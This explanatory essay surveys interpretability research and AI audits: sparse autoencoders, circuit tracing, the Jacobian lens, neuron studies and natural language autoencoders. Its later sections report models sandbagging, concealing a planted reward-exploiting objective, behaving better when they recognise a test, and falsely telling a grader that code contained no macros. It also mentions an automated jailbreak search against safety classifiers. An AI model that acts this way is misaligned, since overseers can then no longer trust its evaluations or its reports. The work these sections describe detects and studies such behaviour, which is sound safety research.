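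Nanda has argued that interpretability needs less computing power, so it might benefit more from the same labour. In Cotra's simple model, if AI multiplies labour by ten and computing power doesn't change, research speeds up by a factor of 10^a, where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the work depends on labour. When labour and computing power matter equally, a is 0.5 and research goes 3.2 times as fast. When a is 0.8, it goes 6.3 times as fast. With c = 2 and Amodei's original figures, s has to exceed 5, so a has to exceed about 0.7.

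That is plausible for work on small models, where an experiment may take minutes, but less so if researchers have to run the largest models millions of times. The calculation's weakest assumption is that AI helps interpretability researchers as much as it helps the people who train models. A training team can quickly see whether a change improved a score, but an interpretability team may need weeks of argument to decide whether an explanation is correct. AI can't shorten that process much unless people trust its judgement.

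Developers may have no better option than to rely on such a speed-up. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the period of rapid acceleration. In the formula, s would have to rise sharply just when c is rising fastest.

### Automated interpretability

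Some parts of interpretability would be impractical without automation. If a person took one minute to label each of the 30 million features that Anthropic found in one model, the job would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and said in 2025 that Anthropic was trying to automate the search for them.

Automation has since worked very well in a related area of safety research. Anthropic built a system that looks for jailbreaks in the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, and compared it with members of the public competing for rewards. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the people had weeks or months. Success was easy to recognise, because a jailbreak either gets past the classifier or doesn't.

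In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes to make questions about a model's hidden behaviour almost as easy to check. Transluce, a research organisation, plans to train an AI system on a huge number of experiments on another model until the system can answer questions such as "Does the model have an objective it wouldn't admit to if asked directly?"

Each question has to be written as a short computer program. For example, to test whether a model sandbags, or deliberately does badly when its abilities are being tested, the program generates 20 tasks of some type, such as moderately difficult coding problems. It gives the model each task twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. Another AI system rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10. If the average is 7.8 without the label and 5.9 with it, the difference of 1.9 exceeds the program's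 threshold of 1.5, so the program reports sandbagging.

The oversight system would learn to predict the results of such programs. It would also learn to work backwards, so that if told the difference is above 1.5, it would suggest which types of task are likely to produce that result. Auditors could then run the program on those tasks to check whether the system was right. The method isn't limited to inputs and outputs, because other programs could change the model's activations or retrain it and measure the effect.

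If this works, it could greatly increase s, because a computer can generate and run these experiments without waiting for people. Steinhardt says the training data "can never be 'wrong'", since each example records what a program returned. But a program can return a correct number that doesn't answer the question, so somebody still has to decide whether the program measures sandbagging. For instance, the label might make the model write shorter answers, which the other AI system then rates as less skilful.

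The plan could also make interpretability more dependent on computing power, and so reduce the advantage that both Nanda and Cotra's model suggest it has. Transluce wants to scale the system up in stages that it compares to the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The system learns from experiments on one model, and a new release may require many new experiments. If AI developers release models faster, there is less time for each audit, which is the difficulty Anthropic mentioned when it set its goal in February. Transluce published the plan in July 2026 with tests to show at each stage whether it was on track, so the plan's value as evidence depends on the test results.

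### Discoveries that also speed up capabilities

Someone who discovers how a model works may also discover how to improve it. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to new designs. Such a discovery speeds up capabilities (c) as well as interpretability (s). If it makes interpretability 20% faster and capabilities 5% faster, the ratio of s to c rises by about 14%, so interpretability still gains on capabilities. If it speeds up both equally, whichever would have come first still does, but governments and companies have less time to prepare for powerful AI.

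Keeping the riskiest findings private would have drawbacks too. Anthropic said it redacted the METR assessment to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the best evidence about c. If laboratories treated their interpretability findings the same way, academics would struggle to build on them, and it would be harder to fulfil Amodei's hope that the whole scientific community would join in.

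### How to measure who is ahead

Measuring s, how much AI speeds up interpretability research, would help more than better forecasts of powerful AI. Every few months, researchers could run the same kind of auditing game on the newest models, planting flaws that are about as hard to find each time. They would record what share of the flaws each team found, how often it reported flaws that weren't there, and how many hours it took. If some teams used AI and others didn't, comparing their hours would give a rough value for s.

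Suppose unaided teams need 60 hours to find most of the flaws, and AI-aided teams find the same share in 20 hours with no more false alarms. AI has then made the task three times as fast. With c near 2, the ratio is 1.5, well short of the 2.5 that Amodei's original dates require. If the aided teams needed only 10 hours, the ratio would be 3, which would favour interpretability. Some teams should also use only black-box methods, since AI might be speeding up the reading of transcripts without improving anyone's understanding of the model's internals.

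The trend over several rounds would matter more than any single result. If teams find a growing share of the flaws as models become more capable, interpretability is catching up. If the share falls even though the teams are getting faster, W is growing more quickly than they can reduce it. Anthropic's 2027 goal would be a good occasion to publish these figures, because readers can't judge a claim about "most model problems" without knowing how many problems there were and how many the tools found.

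## How much of a model current methods explain

To claim that a tool finds most of a model's problems, researchers need some idea of how much of the model it covers. They may be able to name a part of a model, such as a feature that responds to Texas, or explain one behaviour, such as how the model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. People who worry about deception mostly want to rule a behaviour out, for example by showing that the model would never deliberately name the wrong capital. That takes far more knowledge than explaining a single answer. By late 2026 researchers were fairly good at naming parts and could explain some short, simple behaviours, but they had no reliable way to rule out a complex behaviour in a large model.

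Sharkey and colleagues define reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing those descriptions. Much of the argument over whether this is tractable is about which parts to use. Many neurons, the obvious candidates, respond to unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic therefore used features found by sparse autoencoders instead.

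### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder first encodes an activation as a much longer list of numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and replaces negative results with zero, so most features end up at zero. It then decodes the list by multiplying each feature's vector by that feature's strength and adding the results, which gives an approximate copy of the activation.

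Training adjusts the weights and arrows to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = (distance between the activation and its copy)² + λ × (number of active features)

The squared distance penalises an inaccurate copy, and the other term penalises using many features. Researchers choose λ, the penalty for each active feature, and the number of features in the autoencoder. They don't specify which concepts the features should represent. People or AI systems label the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them most.

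The two-neuron network described earlier, which stored concepts A, B and C as three arrows, illustrates the trade-off. When A and B are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The table compares four ways to describe this activation, under a low penalty and a high one.

| Description | Squared distance | Active features | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, each at strength 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
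| A alone, at strength 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| No features | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One merged feature, "A and B" | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the autoencoder has only the features A, B and C, the correct description gives the lowest loss at the low sparsity penalty. At the high penalty, leaving both concepts out gives the lowest loss. If the autoencoder has room for a merged feature, using it gives the lowest loss at either penalty, even though the model stores A and B separately. An autoencoder can therefore reach a very low loss with features that aren't the model's own concepts.

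*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests of four leading designs on artificial data, which the researchers generated from features they had chosen. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Nobody can run the same check on a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

### Thirty million features and a billion concepts

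Anthropic first used the technique on a single-layer language model in October 2023, and seven months later on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time, where it found about 30 million features. Amodei later compared that number with his estimate that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

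The ratio is less informative than it looks. Researchers decide in advance how many features an autoencoder has, so a bigger one will have more features whether or not the model has more concepts. A count also doesn't measure how often each feature is active. Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 features, of which 990 have clear meanings and are each active on one word in 10,000, while the other ten are unclear and are each active on one word in ten. Then 99% of the features are clear, but over 10,000 words the clear ones are active 990 times and the unclear ones 10,000 times, so most of the activity comes from features that nobody can interpret.

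Google DeepMind's researchers found a milder version of this problem. Some features in their autoencoders were active on more than a tenth of words and were often hard to interpret. The loss allowed this because it penalized the average number of active features, regardless of how evenly activity was spread among them. Adding a penalty for frequent activity largely removed these features but slightly reduced accuracy. The team recommends weighting each feature's interpretability score by how often the feature is active.

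### Tests against simpler methods

In March 2025, that team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They had asked whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, a task that matters for its own sake. They reasoned that if an autoencoder had found the model's real concepts, a detector built from a few of them should ignore accidental patterns in the training examples. It should therefore hold up better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe, which can use any pattern.

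They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. To make the test harder, they disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen in training. They also included harmless prompts that contained alarming text, such as prompts that only asked the model to repeat the text in capital letters. All the detectors read activations from the same layer of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights.

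If someone picked one harmful and one harmless prompt at random from the unfamiliar set, the ordinary probe would rate the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

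The team also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's copies of the activations instead of the originals. Its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by about 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. That loss can't fully explain why the detectors built from a few features did worse, because their scores fell by more. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes.

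Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* over a wide range of datasets, choosing difficult conditions where they thought autoencoders might have an advantage. Detectors built from autoencoder features rarely did better, and mainly when many of the training labels were wrong or there were few examples. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that how accurately an autoencoder copies activations may be a poor guide to how useful it is. The two teams shared two members, so the studies aren't fully independent, but Smith and colleagues also cite other researchers' negative results on steering models and making them forget things.

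Autoencoders did help with exploring data. One feature that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected the data before training any detectors, so the winning probe's success was partly due to the autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also catch such mistakes.

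These experiments are strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect something researchers can already define and collect examples of. They are weaker evidence against using them to find something nobody has thought of, which an ordinary probe can't do. DeepMind's team still stopped prioritizing autoencoders, arguing that if they were a real breakthrough, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

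### Tracing the route from Dallas to Austin

Even a perfect list of a model's features would not explain how earlier features produce later ones. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing this, called circuit tracing, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons compute instead of copying an activation. They then give the model one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The resulting graph includes error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The researchers discard weak connections and manually group similar features.

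For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed the route through "Texas" that Amodei describes. It also showed a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly working out the answer and partly recalling an association. To test this account, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the real model with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

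The method gave its developers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, which is unlikely to be a random sample, because the method is more likely to work on prompts with simple explanations. The original graphs also did not explain why the model attended to particular earlier words at each step. Anthropic added a method for explaining this in July 2025. The same month, it published a small worked example in which a transcoder's mechanism did not match the network's own.

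A feature's label can also seem plausible but miss what the feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features in similar layers that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature turned out to be about green's computer colour code. When the researchers asked for that code instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

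They then tested whether a language model could tell such features apart by giving it ten groups of three to five similar features and asking which one in each group would change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that activated each feature most. When it also saw the later features that each one feeds into, its score improved to 0.381. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so many existing labels probably contain little information about what their features do.

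### Why one explained answer doesn't explain the model

A traced circuit describes a model's computation on one prompt. To say what the model would do in general, researchers would have to read its weights as a programmer reads code. Superposition may make this hard even if they have identified the features perfectly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that the features still share the same limited set of numbers between layers, so the connections between features get mixed up.

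In the example of the three arrows, suppose that a feature in a later layer reads the activation along B's arrow. Whenever A is active, that feature receives −0.5. A therefore has a substantial connection to the later feature in the weights, although the network never learned to relate them. A and the later feature may never be active together in training, in which case the connection does no harm. But someone reading the weights can't easily tell it from one that the network uses.

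In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active at the same time across millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). If researchers could identify the accidental connections, they could delete them and interpret the rest. Turner and colleagues studied this problem in a single-layer model, where they could score every connection by how much it affected the output and whether it helped. Deleting connections just because they never mattered in the sample would be risky, since a mechanism for rare situations might look the same as an accidental connection.

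### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's main new method of that year. The lens translates an activation into a list of words the model is likely to output, either next or later, and does not use autoencoders.

To build the lens, researchers calculate how a very small change to an activation in an earlier layer would change the model's final layer. The result is a table called a Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each number in the final layer changes with each number in the earlier layer. The researchers average these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one table per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by its layer's table, then apply the model's own final step for turning numbers into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are the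 reading.

Averaging an activation's effects across prompts separates what it generally means from what it happens to do in one prompt. For example, raising one number in the activation by 1 might raise the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt and by 1 in another, while changing the score for "ant" by +2 in the first and −2 in the second. The average effects are then 2 for "spider" and 0 for "ant". If the number is 1.5 in a new prompt, it adds 3 to the reading for "spider" and nothing to the reading for "ant".

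In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the computation, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while asking about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to those for China. Claude was evidently using one representation for all four questions, which should make it easier to interpret.

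The patterns the lens finds make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity and hold a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed these patterns, Claude could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens therefore seems best suited to studying deliberate reasoning, and it might reveal little about a bad habit that training had made automatic.

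The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting each layer's activations into clusters and calculating a separate table for each cluster. They then combined the tables into one using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The resulting J++ lens is as easy to use as the original and was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

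Anthropic invited Neel Nanda to comment on the original lens, and he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* he calls the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling. He considered whether replacing "France" might work only because its pattern resembles that of "Paris". Anthropic's experiments count against this explanation, because replacing the intermediate concept worked much better than replacing the answer. But in some of the prompts he looked at in Qwen, the two worked about equally well.

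Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations during an audit, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He adds that hardly any existing technique does better, and that the lens shows the variables in a computation but not the algorithm. Someone who sees "spider" and then "8" can guess that the model looked up the number of legs, but the lens doesn't show how. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in whole sentences, also show what a model represents at a given moment.

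### A second look at neurons

Other researchers have gone back to studying neurons, which the field abandoned in 2023. Cammarata, who had helped to establish the older view, argued in October 2026 that most neurons are understandable after all. A neuron can do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so each sign counts as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of poles seem to have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had rated about 1.7% of an older model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

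Part of the change comes from what researchers count as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think it mixed unrelated things. Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures grow this way and that the field misread the original evidence for superposition. The essay acknowledges that the 90% depends on where one draws the line, especially for weak activations.

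*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from a related model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these groups, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe what each neuron does. Another model could use these descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since passages that activate a neuron for Colorado, for example, are not hard to tell from random text. In a harder test, the researchers simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description alone. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could have.

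Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent if judged by what activates it, but its contribution is the same each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Storing a fact usually takes many neurons, but most of these represent related concepts. They read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, so errors in the lens could affect their results.

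In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the running total that passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons, because networks have more need to compress concepts in the running total and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, the earlier example with three arrows still describes the running total, but researchers could avoid the problem by studying the neurons.

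### More neurons in larger models

Clean parts don't help much if there are too many to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models to find how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the other three families of ordinary models tested, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

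If each neuron had a perfect ten-word description, a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model chose one token would be almost three million words long. Most of those neurons probably do routine work that an investigator can safely ignore, but the investigator first has to know which ones they are.

Explaining narrower behaviors takes a manageable number of components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers connected with the nonprofit Transluce, reports that neurons describe a computation about as compactly as autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers also found a neuron circuit for getting from a city to its state and then to the capital, much like the one for Dallas. These tasks involve only a step or two, and anyone can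 check the answers at a glance. An agent's decision to conceal a mistake may depend on thousands of earlier words and several competing aims, so a circuit for verb agreement is little evidence that researchers could trace such a decision.

### How to tell whether a model is understood

The claims in this debate rest on quite different measurements.

| Claim | What a researcher has to show | Evidence so far |
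|---|---|---|
| "This neuron or feature means X" | The description predicts when the part is active and what it does | Good for many neurons when strongly active; weaker for their effects |
| "The model gave this answer because of X" | Changing X changes the answer, and the rest of the graph matters little | Satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts in the 2025 work |
| "The model will never do Y" | No mechanism for Y exists anywhere, including in situations nobody has tried | None for complex behaviour in large models |

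Researchers would not reach the last row by explaining more single answers. Suppose they could fully explain any decision, picked 1,000 at random, and found no deception. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the model's decisions involve deception, but only in situations like those in the sample. If the model makes a million decisions a day, up to about 3,000 of them could still be deceptive.

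Average loss can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a mechanism matters for one token in 100,000, and removing it would triple the loss on that token. Average loss would rise by only 0.002%. A 2.9% rise, which Tigges and colleagues reasonably call modest, could therefore result from losing more than a thousand such mechanisms.

Sharkey and colleagues set a more demanding standard, defining understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. In reply to the neuron results, testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text may make the problem look easier than it is.

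In a fair test, one group would look inside a coding agent and explain when it deletes its logs. A second group, without seeing the explanation, would invent 200 situations unlike those the first group studied. One person would then predict the agent's choices from the explanation alone, and another would predict them from transcripts of its past behaviour. If the explanation gave 180 correct predictions and the transcripts gave 176, looking inside the model would have added almost nothing. If the transcripts gave only 130, the explanation would have captured something they didn't reveal.

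Researchers wouldn't have to explain a whole model if they could permanently remove the parts they didn't understand and still have a useful model. The results on neurons don't yet allow this, because the 92.2% of activations that Tigges and colleagues switched off belong to different neurons on each token. A neuron that can be switched off on one token may be essential on the next.

How good an explanation must be depends on its use. A rough one is enough to suggest fixes for a faulty agent, since the developer can test the fixes. But a developer who plans to trust a model because a scan found no deception has to know how often the scan misses deception. To show with 95% confidence that the scan misses fewer than one case in 1,000, the developer would need to test it on about 3,000 models or situations with known deception, as varied as the cases it would face in practice, and it would have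 to catch every one.

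## What internal methods find that behavioural tests miss

Researchers can't easily measure how often an audit misses flaws in an ordinary model, because nobody has a full list of that model's flaws. So they plant flaws, or return to models that have already misbehaved, and compare what auditors learn with and without access to the internals. So far, internal methods have mostly helped explain behaviour that somebody had already noticed. They have also revealed signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. There is much less evidence that they find dangerous tendencies that behavioural tests would have missed.

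### A model with a hidden objective

Several experiments use the same planted flaw, taken from an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in March 2025. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers in place of a person. The flaw in the game's model was a hidden objective to exploit errors in that scoring.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this objective. Its makers trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, while others could hurt people, such as a preference against advice to see a doctor. Further training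 taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal this. Unexpected chocolate in a recipe is only a symptom, and to win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models.

Several human teams found the flaw in the original game, some with help from interpretability tools. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes on this task relied crucially on access to the training data. AI agents that later replaced the human auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but not with one trained on a collection that excluded them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked as a complicated search engine for documents that revealed the flaw. A developer can search its own training data without looking inside the model, so these successes are fairly weak evidence for interpretability.

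### A perfect score that depended on the test

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% once Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being evaluated. Researchers can try to make a test more realistic, but they have to hope that the model no longer recognises it. Suppressing the internal patterns associated with being tested shows more directly whether recognition affects the result.

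The experiment shows that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the test. It doesn't show what the score would otherwise have been, and the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. Changing a model's activations can impair its judgement in general, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of an equally large random change. The patterns might also overlap with something useful, such as wariness of suspicious requests.

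According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers concluded that the model wasn't being malicious, since people also behave better when they think someone is watching. That may be a fair account of its motives, but it doesn't help a developer predict what the model will do when it thinks nobody is watching. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Sonnet 4.5 too, and its *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that establishing whether a model will misbehave given the opportunity is much harder than establishing what it can do.

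The model's awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, as cheema notes. The audit could be badly misleading if this awareness led the model to behave well in all of those transcripts, but it might be accurate if the awareness only led the model to choose more cautious phrasing. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on each new model would help distinguish these cases.

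### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate an activation into a short passage of English. Anthropic acknowledges that trained researchers still have to carefully interpret the results of older tools such as sparse autoencoders.

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training adjusts both to make this quantity as small as possible:

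error = average of (distance between the activation and its reconstruction)²

Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8). If the verbaliser writes "a question from a Russian speaker", the reconstructor might produce (0.5, 0.7), with an error of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the verbaliser writes only "some text", the reconstructor might produce (0.1, 0.1), with an error of 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74. The verbaliser therefore learns to write descriptions like the first.

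Researchers judge the result by comparing this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives 0.3, the NLA has captured 70% of the variation. Anthropic's NLAs captured between 60% and 80% of it.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers now first train both models on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which give its guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This keeps the descriptions readable, though it could bias them towards what such thoughts are supposed to sound like. To check for hidden codes, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them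 into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What NLAs revealed about Claude models

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had begun to treat the user as a native Russian speaker before it reached that word. It still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led the team to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

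Anyone could see that the model was answering in the wrong language. The team used the NLA to work out where to look for the cause, then confirmed it in the training data, so they didn't have to trust the NLA's output.

Another case looked more like dishonesty. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. Circuit tracing also showed that the model's own answer influenced its response more than the calculator's did. The descriptions mentioned deception only as the model gave its answer, which the researchers took to mean that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

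Researchers can test part of this explanation by observing the model's behaviour. If the model reports 491 because it computed the sum without the calculator, it should report the calculator's wrong answer when a sum is too hard for it to compute alone. An NLA can thus save researchers time by suggesting which behavioural experiment to run.

NLAs also revealed reasoning about grading. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a line declaring that it hadn't. The NLA described the line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so. A reviewer who compared the declaration with the program would have caught the false statement, but only the internal evidence suggested that it was deliberate.

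*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest of findings about an early version of the same model, describes a similar case. The model accidentally saw the answer to a problem, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error to make the result look plausible. Features related to avoiding suspicion were active at the time. The final version showed neither this behaviour nor another severe one covered in the digest.

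### Awareness that a model does not express

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if the description of any of them referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Noqta, a technology website, gives rates of about 16% for tests that tempt the model to take destructive actions while coding, 26% for an ordinary coding benchmark, and under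 1% for real conversations.

Nobody can look up what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal patterns associated with being tested and fell when they weakened them. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to sound more like real requests. These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but they don't show that a rate of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

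The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than reading what the model wrote. Suppose a response is 5,000 tokens long and shows awareness in only 40 of them. A random sample of 50 tokens would miss all 40 about two times in three. Checking every token would solve this, but the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a 10,000-token response would need five million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much more than that, yet the agents that most need auditing often produce far longer transcripts.

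### Invented explanations

NLAs often describe things that aren't there. When Opus 4.6 processed a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. As is usual with these errors, the general theme was right but the detail was wrong. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so auditors look for repeated themes and give less weight to single statements.

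These rules come from claims about the text, because researchers can check those by reading it. Researchers can't check a claim such as "the model is looking for an excuse to continue" that way. The rules may still work for claims about a model's thinking, but that is an assumption.

Because the verbaliser is a capable language model, it may recognise a situation from the activation and infer what a model would probably be thinking there, even if the activation contains no such thought. A probe is too simple to make such inferences, but nobody would have thought to train one for "secretly believes that the user is Russian".

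### Benchmark results

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model that exploits errors in reward models. They asked an AI agent to find the root cause of its behaviour, and varied the agent's tools. According to Noqta, agents with an NLA identified the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the baselines. The agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent prompted the model until it put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models.

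A success rate of 15% is more useful than it sounds if auditors can easily repeat the process, because ten independent attempts have an 80% chance of at least one success. But someone has to recognise a correct report among the ten. If each attempt on a sound model has an independent 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one false report.

Several details make the result weaker evidence about real audits. The researchers read the activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models. Auditors of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The NLA helped agents find the idea that connected the model's odd habits, but not many more of the habits themselves. When agents could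 search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the fictional study, searching worked well alone and the NLA added nothing. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the experiment.

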